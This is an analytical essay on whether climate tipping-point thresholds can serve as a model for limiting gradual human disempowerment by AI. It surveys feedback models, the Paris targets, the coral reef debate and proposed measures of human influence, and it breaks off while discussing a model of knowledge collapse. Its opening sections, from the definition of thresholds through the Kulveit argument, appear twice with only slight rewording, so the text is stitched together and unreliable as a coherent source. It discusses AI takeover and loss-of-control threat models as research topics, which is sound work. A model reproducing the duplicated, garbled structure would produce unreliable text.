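# Where the comparison between climate thresholds and AI disempowerment breaks down

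## What is a climate threshold, and why look for one in AI disempowerment?

A climate threshold, or climate tipping point, is a level of warming or some other pressure beyond which part of the Earth system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Ice sheets, rainforests and ocean currents may all have them. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. Nobody has shown that it will happen. Some people who worry about it look to climate policy for a model, because climate change is also a harm that builds up from many small contributions, and because governments have spent more than thirty years trying to manage it with the help of danger limits. They decide what level would be too dangerous, measure how far away it is, and try to act before reaching it.

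In discussions of climate, "threshold" can mean either a property of nature or a number that people negotiate. How far the method applies to AI disempowerment depends on which of these it relies on.

### How a system tips

Climate scientists call an outside push on a system a forcing. The main one today is extra carbon dioxide in the air. The change a forcing causes usually sets off feedbacks, which are called reinforcing if they enlarge the change and stabilising if they shrink it.

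Sea ice is the standard case. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so warming that melts ice brings more warming. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a review of how different sciences use the idea, give figures for the Arctic. One degree of warming there removes roughly 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker surface then adds another 0.3 to 0.5°C to the region. Whether such a loop runs away depends on its gain, g, which is the amount of new change that one unit of change produces on each trip round the loop:

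Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

When the feedback strength g is 0.4, one degree of warming brings 0.4 more, then 0.16, then 0.064, and the total settles at about 1.67 degrees. The feedback amplifies the initial warming, but each round adds less. Above g = 1, each round adds more than the last, and the warming continues even if its original cause stops. A reinforcing feedback therefore creates a tipping point only if it is strong enough, and Abrams and colleagues doubt that Arctic sea ice has a tipping point in the strict sense.

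The simplest system that does tip has two stable states. Picture a ball resting in the left-hand of two valleys, with a ridge between them. Forcing tilts the whole landscape to the right. If x is the ball's position and f the forcing, one equation describes its motion:

dx/dt = x − x³ + f

With no forcing (f = 0), the ball can rest at −1 or +1, and the ridge is at 0. If the ball starts at −1 and f rises slowly, its resting place has moved to about −0.63 by the time f reaches 0.38. When f rises by another 0.005, to about 0.385, the left valley flattens out and merges with the ridge, and the ball rolls across to about +1.15, nearly five times as far as it had moved until then.

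Lowering f back to 0.38 hardly moves the ball, because the ball is in the right-hand valley and that valley is still there. Even with no forcing, the ball rests at +1. It returns only when f reaches about −0.385, a push just as hard in the opposite direction, because the right-hand valley then disappears. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

Shallow lakes behave in much the same way. Fertiliser run-off feeds algae, the algae shade out the bottom plants that held the sediment in place, and the water turns murky. To clear it, managers typically have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it first turned murky. In oceanographer Henry Stommel's model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm, salty water north, f is the inflow of fresh water. Beyond a certain inflow, the circulation's "on" state no longer exists.

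Abrams and colleagues reserve the term "tipping point" for changes that combine self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. Persistence means that the system will not return to its earlier state on its own, though people may still be able to restore it, as engineers do after a power grid collapses. An abrupt change can also be slow. An ice sheet takes millennia to collapse, which is abrupt only relative to the time it took to form. The threshold can also move. How much forest the Amazon can lose before it dies back on a large scale depends on temperature, rainfall and fire as well as on felling.

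In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have stretched the term "tipping point" to cover everything from ocean circulation to clean-energy prices and food waste. They are especially wary of applying it to social systems, where large changes tend to have roots going back decades and people can judge irreversibility only in hindsight. AI disempowerment would be a change in a social system, so their warning applies to it directly.

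### Physical thresholds and policy limits

A number in a climate treaty is different from a physical tipping point, where a stable state disappears. Governments adopted the founding treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in May 1992, and it came into force in March 1994 (*Fourth Assessment Report*, 2007, by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel). Article 2 commits the parties to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). They should reach that level "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change", while keeping food production safe and allowing economic development to continue.

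The article gives no number and doesn't define "dangerous". No instrument can measure danger, so people have to decide which losses count and how much loss is too much. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the clause's history, surveys competing definitions. The time-frame clause makes how fast the climate warms matter as well as how much. A forest that could adjust to a given warming over several centuries may die if the same warming happens in one, even though no stable state has disappeared.

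The Paris Agreement of 2015 set temperature goals of 1.5°C and 2°C. Worry about tipping points played some part in the choice, but Kopp and colleagues trace the goals mostly to evidence of economic harm and a wish to protect the most vulnerable places. They call the goals policy benchmarks, meant to limit cumulative damage. The physical thresholds are uncertain, in some cases by whole degrees, and nothing in the climate system singles out 1.5°C.

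People often mistake temperature targets such as 1.5°C for physical thresholds. Kopp and colleagues report that interviews and surveys found this confusion common among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations. They suspect it will damage scientists' credibility if the world passes 1.5°C and no obvious crash follows. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on AI safety by a climate campaigner, describes a similar problem. The climate movement had let people come to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain in a hurry that it had not lost. The essay also grants that the number was useful, because it focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to.

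A policy limit can be worth having even where there is no physical threshold. Proof that human influence would decline smoothly as AI takes over more decisions would not by itself invalidate the comparison with climate, because governments can agree on a limit for a harm that worsens smoothly. Advocates of the comparison would, however, have to accept that the limit was a policy choice and stop claiming to have discovered it.

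### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk center on a moment when machines seize control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how catastrophe could happen without such a moment. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures satisfy human wants tolerably well, though not completely or automatically, and ask what keeps them doing so.

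Part of the answer is that people control these systems explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that the systems need people to run, which gives people implicit control. Firms cannot operate without workers and customers. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Ideas and customs spread only through people, and those that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with them. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems work without it. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes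 and so can listen less to its citizens.

AI then removes the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to others. A technology that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves them no obvious work to move to. This can happen without anyone intending it and without AI systems seeking power. Companies that insist on human review lose business to those that do not, and governments that keep slow human analysts fall behind their rivals. Young people do not train for a profession they expect to be automated soon, which speeds up its automation.

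I think the rest of the argument depends on the claim that the explicit and implicit controls weaken together.

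## What is a climate threshold, and why look for one in AI disempowerment?

A climate threshold, or tipping point, is a level of warming or some other pressure beyond which part of the Earth system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Ice sheets, rainforests and ocean currents may all have them. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. Nobody has shown that it will happen. Some people who worry about it look to climate policy for a model, because climate change is also a harm that builds up from many small contributions, and because governments have spent more than thirty years trying to manage it with the help of danger limits. Using such a limit means deciding what level would be too dangerous, measuring how far away it is, and acting before reaching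 it.

In the climate case, "threshold" can mean either a property of nature or a number that people negotiate. How far the method carries over to AI disempowerment depends on which of these it relies on.

### How a system tips

Climate scientists call an outside push on a system a forcing. Extra carbon dioxide in the air is the main one today. The change a forcing causes usually sets off feedbacks. Reinforcing feedbacks enlarge the change, and stabilising feedbacks shrink it.

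Sea ice is the standard case. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so warming that melts ice brings more warming. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a review of how different sciences use the idea, give figures for the Arctic. One degree of warming there removes roughly 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker surface then adds another 0.3 to 0.5°C to the region. Whether such a loop runs away depends on its gain, g, which is the amount of new change that one unit of change produces on each trip round the loop:

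Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

At g = 0.4, one degree of warming causes another 0.4 degrees, then 0.16, then 0.064, so the feedback amplifies the warming to a total of about 1.67 degrees and then fades. Above g = 1, each round is bigger than the last, and the change continues even if the original push stops. So a reinforcing feedback creates a tipping point only if it is strong enough, and Abrams and colleagues doubt that Arctic sea ice has a tipping point in the strict sense.

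The simplest system that does tip has two stable states. Picture a ball resting in the left-hand of two valleys, with a ridge between them. Forcing tilts the whole landscape to the right. If x is the ball's position and f the forcing, one equation describes its motion:

dx/dt = x − x³ + f

With no forcing (f = 0), the ball can rest at −1 or +1, and the ridge stands at 0. If the ball starts at −1 and f rises slowly, its resting place moves only to about −0.63 by the time f reaches 0.38. When f rises about 0.005 more, to roughly 0.385, the left valley flattens out and merges with the ridge, and the ball rolls across to about +1.15, nearly five times as far as it moved during the first 0.38 of forcing.

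Lowering f back to 0.38 barely moves the ball, because it sits in the right-hand valley, which still exists. Even removing the forcing entirely leaves the ball at +1. The right-hand valley disappears and the ball returns only when f falls to about −0.385, an equally hard push in the opposite direction. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

Shallow lakes behave in much the same way. Fertiliser run-off feeds algae, the algae shade out the bottom plants that kept the sediment in place, and the water turns murky. To clear it, managers typically have to cut nutrients far below the level at which the water first clouded over. The Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, is another example. In the oceanographer Henry Stommel's model of it, f is the inflow of fresh water, and beyond a certain inflow the circulation's "on" state no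 longer exists.

Abrams and colleagues reserve the term "tipping point" for changes that combine self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. By persistence they mean that the system will not go back on its own, though people may still be able to restore it, as engineers do after a power grid collapses. An abrupt change can still be slow. An ice sheet takes millennia to collapse, which is abrupt only compared with the time it took to form. The threshold can also move. For example, how much forest the Amazon can lose before it dies back on a large scale depends on temperature, rainfall and fire as well as on felling.

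In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have stretched the term "tipping point" to cover subjects as different as ocean circulation, clean-energy prices and food waste. They are especially wary of applying it to social systems, where large changes tend to have roots going back decades and people can judge irreversibility only in hindsight. Disempowerment would be a change in a social system, so their warning applies to it directly.

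### Physical thresholds and policy limits

The number in a climate treaty is a different kind of thing from a tipping point, where the valley disappears. The founding treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in May 1992 and which came into force in March 1994, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Article 2 commits the parties to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). They should reach that level "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change", while keeping food production safe and allowing economic development to continue.

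The article gives no number and doesn't define "dangerous." No instrument measures danger, so somebody has to decide which losses count and how much loss is too much. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the clause's history, surveys a series of proposed definitions. The article's time-frame clause makes the speed of warming matter as well as the level. A forest that could adjust to a given warming over several centuries may die if the same warming happens in one, even though no stable state has disappeared.

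The 2015 Paris Agreement set temperature goals of 1.5°C and 2°C. Concern about tipping points played some part in them, but Kopp and colleagues trace the goals mostly to evidence of economic harm and a wish to protect the most vulnerable. They call the goals policy benchmarks, meant to limit cumulative damage. The physical thresholds are uncertain, in some cases by whole degrees, and 1.5°C has no special significance in the climate system.

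People often confuse policy targets with physical thresholds. Kopp and colleagues report that interviews and surveys found this confusion common among participants in climate negotiations in 2017. They suspect it will damage scientists' credibility if the world passes 1.5°C and no obvious crash follows. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on AI safety by a climate campaigner, describes a similar problem within the climate movement. The movement had let people come to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain quickly that it had not lost. The essay grants that the number had been useful because it focused attention and gave advocates a standard to hold governments to.

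A policy limit can be worth having even where there is no physical threshold. Governments can agree to limit a harm that worsens smoothly, so proof that AI would reduce human influence smoothly, with no sudden drop, would not by itself invalidate the comparison with climate thresholds. Advocates of a limit would have to acknowledge that they had chosen where to set it.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

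Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk centre on a moment when machines seize control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe without such a moment. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures satisfy human wants tolerably well, though neither completely nor automatically, and ask what keeps them doing so.

People control these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have implicit control because the systems run on people. Firms cannot operate without workers and customers. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Ideas and customs spread only through people, and those that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with them. In the United States, labour has taken around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending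 makes up about 70% of it, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and can listen less to its citizens.

AI then removes the dependence on people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to others. A technology that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves them with no obvious alternative. This can happen without anyone intending it and without AI systems seeking power. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. A government that relies on human analysts falls behind its rivals. Young people who expect a profession to disappear do not train for it, which makes it disappear sooner.

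The argument depends on its next step, that explicit and implicit controls weaken together. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works partly because the police and the army may decline to break it up. Once software can do those jobs, people keep formal rights such as the vote but have much less leverage to enforce them. Problems in one system also spread to the others, as when rich companies lobby for the rules they want. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point where people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

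They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Incomes may even rise, through capital ownership or a universal basic income, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes that no human chose. Their cultural example is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Almost everyone would recognise absolute disempowerment as a disaster, but relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom, so a threshold set at the point where people begin to go hungry would miss it.

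Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a related conclusion from the study of complex systems. Under the usual hypothesis, which she calls decisive, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually make institutions less resilient, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and eroded rights leave the world so fragile that a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off market crashes, unrest and war.

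From the start, she compares the accumulation of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. She also cites the climate tipping literature for the idea that a small disturbance can transform a system near a critical threshold. Her scenario fits the picture of the ball and the valleys fairly well, since the valley grows shallower each year until a knock that would once have been harmless sends the ball over the ridge. The picture fits the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues less well, because their world need not collapse. It could keep producing more each year while people matter less, without any sudden jump.

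Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that both accounts include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leave out feedback that counteracts it, such as political mobilisation, open conflict and refusal. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and organise. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, and that automated security forces could suppress protest. But neither work estimates how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure towards disempowerment. A system tips only when reinforcing feedbacks overpower stabilising ones, so without some estimate of both, we cannot tell whether disempowerment has a tipping point or where it would be.

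### Why people want a threshold here

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a takeover, involves no single event that a government could watch for and try to prevent. Each decision to delegate a task to a machine may be sensible on its own, and conventional statistics may improve throughout. Anyone who objects has to explain why delegation should stop now, and a threshold would give them a reason.

Kulveit and colleagues leave as an open research question what the "key thresholds or tipping points" are beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Kasirzadeh says that setting such a threshold would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and constant updating, and leaves that work to others. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) listed the same question as a research priority and added that the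 field still lacks a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even within military AI.

A few works try to fill the gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A weakness it acknowledges is that assessors must first agree on which forms of influence matter, and whose. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point past which normal institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise. Where that point lies depends on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have delegated to it, among other things.

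*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes furthest by reporting a number. In its simulations, AI capability and human capability each run from 0 to 1. Human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95, with the steepest drop near 0.85. This tipping-point shape comes from the model's equations and from settings such as the share of tasks that AI can perform (70%) and the strength of peer pressure to adopt it. Nobody can measure where 0.85 falls in a real economy. The model also tracks skill rather than influence, and a population might lose one while keeping the other.

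Most writers who compare AI with climate change draw on something other than thresholds. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) uses the annual climate conferences to draw lessons on how to run AI summits. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses the European Union's emissions trading scheme as a model for capping and trading permits in advanced AI. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, compares the money and institutions devoted to climate change with the few devoted to loss of control over AI, and considers the imbalance unethical.

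Writers who draw lessons for AI from climate change sometimes doubt that thresholds are useful, when they discuss them at all. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from around the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, treats 1.5°C and 2°C as rallying cries. It expects most AI harms, like climate harms, to worsen gradually. It makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, but argues that this threshold can't be the basis for a safety target because nobody knows where it is. *Notes from the other existential risk* advises AI safety advocates to focus less on how close a supposed threshold is and more on preparations that would work in any scenario.

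The most systematic comparison is Ojanen's *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (*Futures & Foresight Science*, 2025), which compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and cost. Ojanen finds a clearer conflict between generations in the climate case, which may make climate change the harder of the two to govern. Both could end in irreversible lock-in, through climate tipping points or misaligned advanced AI respectively, and he recommends precaution for both. Several of his attributes, including cost and linearity, are relevant to whether a threshold could work. But his question is which problem is harder to govern over the long term, and none of the eight attributes covers whether the people affected would regard the outcome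 as a harm, or whether measuring something would change it.

### What a working threshold needs

For a threshold to guide action, whether nature set it or negotiators did, at least five things have to hold.

1. There is a quantity to measure. Thermometers and air samples do this for the climate. Human influence has no agreed unit.
2. The threshold stays where it is, or moves slowly enough to follow. An ice sheet melts at the same temperature whether or not a treaty mentions that temperature. Companies and governments can rearrange their affairs around a rule.
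3. There is time to act between the warning and the crossing. Article 2 has a clause about time for this reason, although its concern is with ecosystems and food supplies more than with officials.
4. The harm is worth avoiding at the price. Cleaner energy can replace much of what fossil fuels provide. With AI, the delegation that costs people influence may be the very thing that makes the technology useful.
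5. People agree that it is a harm. Few would welcome the loss of a coastline, while many might welcome a world in which machines took the hard decisions.

The climate meets these conditions imperfectly, so it would be unfair to demand that AI meet them perfectly. The differences that matter are structural disanalogies, meaning differences in how the two systems work that remove something the argument from one to the other depends on. A disanalogy is manageable if some identifiable redesign of the threshold restores its function, and fatal if no redesign does. For example, if an index of human influence went out of date every year, assessors could revise it every six months, so the difference would be manageable. If the loss became measurable only after people had lost the power to respond to it, whatever index they chose, the difference would be fatal. To show that a disanalogy is manageable,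 those who defend the comparison have to name the redesign, not just hope that someone will come up with one.

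## How precisely can either threshold be located?

Scientists know some climate thresholds to within half a degree and others hardly at all. The broadest survey is the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. Its science section, *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay et al., 2025), treats whether a system can tip at all under conditions plausible in the coming centuries or millennia separately from how much warming that would take. The second question is usually harder to answer.

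| System | Confidence that it can tip | Warming at which it may tip |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | High | At risk since about 1°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | High, for local and regional groups of reefs | 1 to 1.5°C, central estimate 1.2°C |
| Amazon rainforest | High locally, medium regionally, low for the continent | Below 2°C, perhaps 1.5°C if deforestation continues |
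| Atlantic overturning circulation | Medium | 1.4 to 8°C |
| Arctic summer sea ice | High confidence that it cannot | None |

The threshold range for the Atlantic circulation comes from a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who had low confidence in it. It runs from roughly today's level of warming to far above the 2 to 3°C that current policies would bring.

Suppose, for illustration, that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range. Each 0.1°C of warming within the coral range would add 20 percentage points to the chance of having crossed the threshold (0.1 ÷ 0.5). For the Atlantic circulation, it would add about 1.5 points (0.1 ÷ 6.6). A government might well act on 1.5 points, since a collapse would cool northern Europe by 3 to 5°C. But it could not identify a particular temperature as the threshold, and a range this wide also makes it harder for governments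 to cooperate.

### The first declared crossing

The estimated temperature range for the coral reef threshold is narrow, and the world has already warmed through most of it. That was enough for the Global Tipping Points Report to declare in October 2025, with warming at about 1.4°C, that reefs had become the first part of the Earth system to reach a tipping point.

McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta made no such declaration in their previous report, in 2023, although warming had already passed the central estimate of 1.2°C. Their *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025) explains what changed. Warming in a single year, 2024, had exceeded the upper estimate of 1.5°C. In the worst bleaching event on record, heat stress severe enough to make corals expel the algae that feed them had reached more than 80% of the world's reefs. They had also become more confident that long-term warming would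 reach 1.5°C within a decade. The declaration therefore rested on observed damage and a forecast as well as on measured temperatures.

McField and colleagues call the tipping of coral reefs a process and say that not everything is lost, but Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* gives reefs a more than 99% chance of tipping even if warming stops at 1.5°C. In Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth's First Climate 'Tipping Point,' Scientists Say*, Michael Studivan, a coral ecologist at the University of Miami, agreed with the declaration because reefs no longer get time to recover between shocks.

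Other specialists disagree. *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable* (Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen, 2026) accepts that climate change gravely threatens reefs, but considers the status of coral tipping points uncertain and warns that overconfidence damages trust in scientists. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland also accepts that reefs are declining, but sees emerging evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could stay viable even at 2°C of warming (e-mc2.gr, *Planet's first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*).

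The scientists in this dispute all accept the temperature record but disagree about how fast corals can adapt and whether thousands of reefs, with different species and local pollution, can share one threshold. If Mumby is right, the threshold rises as corals adapt. Experts with the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether the world has crossed even the most precisely located threshold in the table.

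### The case against tipping points

Kopp and colleagues object to the concept of a tipping point as well as to the numbers. People who hear "tipping point" expect a change that is abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying, but changes in the climate often have only some of these properties. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying but slow. Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, but its loss now appears to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Its area shrinks roughly in proportion to the forcing.

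Their more damaging argument is that a wide range such as 1.4 to 8°C may reflect chance as well as ignorance. If it reflected only ignorance of one true threshold, two worlds with identical emissions should have the same outcome. But in at least some global climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others under exactly the same emissions. If the real ocean behaves like those models, there is no single level of warming at which the circulation collapses for research to find.

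They also think the confusion between policy limits and physical thresholds, which they report among climate negotiators, could do practical harm. If scientists knew that several systems would collapse at exactly 1.50°C, governments might be justified in desperate measures, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, to stop warming at 1.49°C. A government that mistook the Paris goal for such a threshold might take the same risks to defend an arbitrary number.

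### The reply

Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the 2008 paper that set off much of this research, told Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established" and that readers of the critique might wrongly conclude otherwise. Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, concede in their 2026 review that single numbers mislead, and replace them with thresholds that depend on several variables. The Amazon may survive the loss of half its trees under some combinations of temperature, rainfall and fire, and collapse after losing a fifth under others. Its threshold is a surface across all these variables, so a single deforestation figure assumes fixed values for temperature, rainfall and fire.

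Treating the threshold as a surface does not explain the role of chance, because identical emissions would still put the ocean on the same side of it. In the mathematics of tipping, pictured as a ball among valleys, the ball can leave its valley in three ways: the valley can disappear, a random knock can push the ball over the ridge, or the landscape can shift too fast for the ball to keep up. Random knocks would explain why climate model runs with identical emissions produce different outcomes, because each run has its own weather.

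Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, show that the speed at which forcing rises can affect whether a system tips. In their simple model, the stable state disappears when the forcing reaches 1. The system does not tip when the forcing rises to 0.7 over 200 units of time, but it does when the same rise takes about 143 units, even though the forcing never comes near 1. A system may also briefly pass its threshold without tipping, because the length of the overshoot matters (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025, *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*).

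This reply supports the idea of tipping as a physical phenomenon. It gives much less support to the idea of a line that governments can stay behind, because staying safe now depends on several variables, on how fast they change and partly on luck. Kopp and colleagues accept that the Atlantic circulation may have more than one stable state, but they reject a critical threshold in forcing alone. The two camps are closer on policy than the exchange suggests. Abrams and colleagues recommend precaution because nobody can map the surface well, and Kopp and colleagues insist that every fraction of a degree matters.

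### What would play the part of temperature?

Everyone in the climate dispute measures warming in degrees Celsius. Lenton, Kopp and Mumby can disagree about reefs and ocean currents because they agree on what warming is and roughly how much has occurred. An equivalent dispute about human influence would start with no agreed definition of influence and no agreed estimate of how much it has changed.

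Börner and Dijkstra's definition of tipping makes clear what is missing. They intend it to apply outside climate science too, and they turn it into a test with three steps:

1. Take a record of the forcing and a record of the system's response, and check whether the response stays in proportion to the forcing.
2. If it does not, check whether the system then settles into a new pattern for at least as long as the change itself took.
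3. Identify a reinforcing feedback that explains the change.

For the Atlantic circulation, the forcing might be carbon dioxide and the response might be the strength of the current, which oceanographers can measure. For gradual disempowerment, the forcing might be how capable AI is or how widely people use it, and the response would be human influence. Someone must decide how to measure human influence before the test can begin.

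Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. They admit this is difficult because many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Several of the measures also track the forcing (how much AI does) more than the response (how much influence people have left).

One proposed economic measure is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. AI systems earn no income of their own, so the money appears as the profits of whoever owns or uses them, and statisticians would have to estimate the part due to AI. The share could also fall while AI's role in the economy grew. If AI did ten times as much work at a twentieth of the price, spending on it would halve.

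They would also count the major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the money that AI systems spend unsupervised. Both counts depend heavily on how "primarily" and "unsupervised" are defined. If a board approves all 200 of the proposals its software puts forward, these would be recorded as 200 human decisions, and the count would omit the software's role in choosing the proposals. A supermarket that lets software reorder its milk adds to unsupervised spending without anyone losing influence that they would miss. A further proposal, to compare wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries, works only while some industries are not AI-heavy, and it ignores who owns them.

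The cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content made by people and the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems. The content measure would miss selection, since people could make every video on a platform while an algorithm decided which ones anybody saw. Surveys can count people who confide in a chatbot, but the count would not distinguish those who become more dependent from those who become better able to deal with their families. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well AI systems can persuade people or invent ideologies. These would measure what the systems could do to a culture, which may be quite different from what they are doing.

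One proposed measure for politics is the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. But tax codes were too complex for most citizens long before AI. An AI system might also explain a difficult law to anyone who asked, or draft a short, clear law that citizens had no chance to influence. Complexity and public influence could therefore rise or fall together. The role of AI in the police and the army is a better measure because it relates directly to the argument that governments depend on people who can refuse orders. Even so, it would overstate the loss of influence in a country where soldiers never refused orders before AI.

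The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues care about, and it is the hardest to measure. A government may do what voters want because of their votes, or because it wanted the same thing anyway. Telling these apart requires estimating what the government would have done if voters had wanted something else.

Combining the measures into an index creates a further problem, because the data don't settle how to weight them. Suppose a country scores 0.5 for economic influence, 0.8 for political and 0.7 for cultural, and the danger line is 0.65. With equal weights it scores 0.67 and is safe. If the economy counts for half, it scores 0.625 and falls below the line. If influence in one system depends on influence in the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, averaging is a mistake and the lowest score may be what matters. The scale of human agency from 0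 to 1 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the same weighting problem.

### Labour's share of income

The measure with the longest record is labour's share of income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, which is the total income from everything the country produces.

Nothing in the economy marks one level of this share as dangerous, and the measured level depends on how the share is defined. Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of around 60%, which is about ten points higher, and much of the gap arises because the lower figure excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work. Whether the share is below a warning level of 55% therefore depends on which definition is used.

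The figure can fall without anyone losing influence. Take an economy with a total income of 100, of which employees receive 50.

- Gross income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out. If companies buy computer chips that last only a few years, the allowance might rise by 4. Total income is then 104 and labour's share is 48.1%, though nobody's pay has changed.
- If employees who earn 3 between them leave to work for themselves, doing the same work for the same money, labour's share drops from 50% to 47%. They have probably gained control over their work.
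- If profits grow faster than wages, labour's share falls. If most of those profits go to workers' pension funds that vote their shares, workers may end up with more say over companies than before.

Total wages can hold steady while workers lose influence. A company might dismiss ten clerks on $50,000 each and pay $500,000 to one manager who runs the AI system that replaced them. Its wage bill is the same, but only one person can now threaten to walk out, instead of ten. Or a law might require a human signature on every loan, so a bank keeps its loan officers on full pay to sign whatever the software recommends.

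Labour's share of national income measures what people are paid for working, while the argument about disempowerment concerns what would happen if they refused to work. These can differ greatly. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn a tiny fraction of national income but can halt a country's flights. Very large changes in labour's share would still be informative. A fall from 50% to 49% could have many causes, but a fall to 20% within a few years would be hard to explain unless a great many people had become unnecessary to their employers. Even that would not show who held influence afterwards, because the displaced workers might own the machines.

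### Models that contain a tipping point

Economists can also build a model of reliance on AI and see whether it has a tipping point. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) do this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own case and also add a little to the shared knowledge. Accurate personal advice from AI makes that effort less worthwhile. A person who stops making it may decide better today, but no longer adds to what the community knows.

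If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their own efforts readily enough, the economy tips into a state where general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the advice remains good. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. The threshold depends on how much people reduce their effort as the advice improves and on how well the community pools what its members learn. Better pooling makes collapse less likely.

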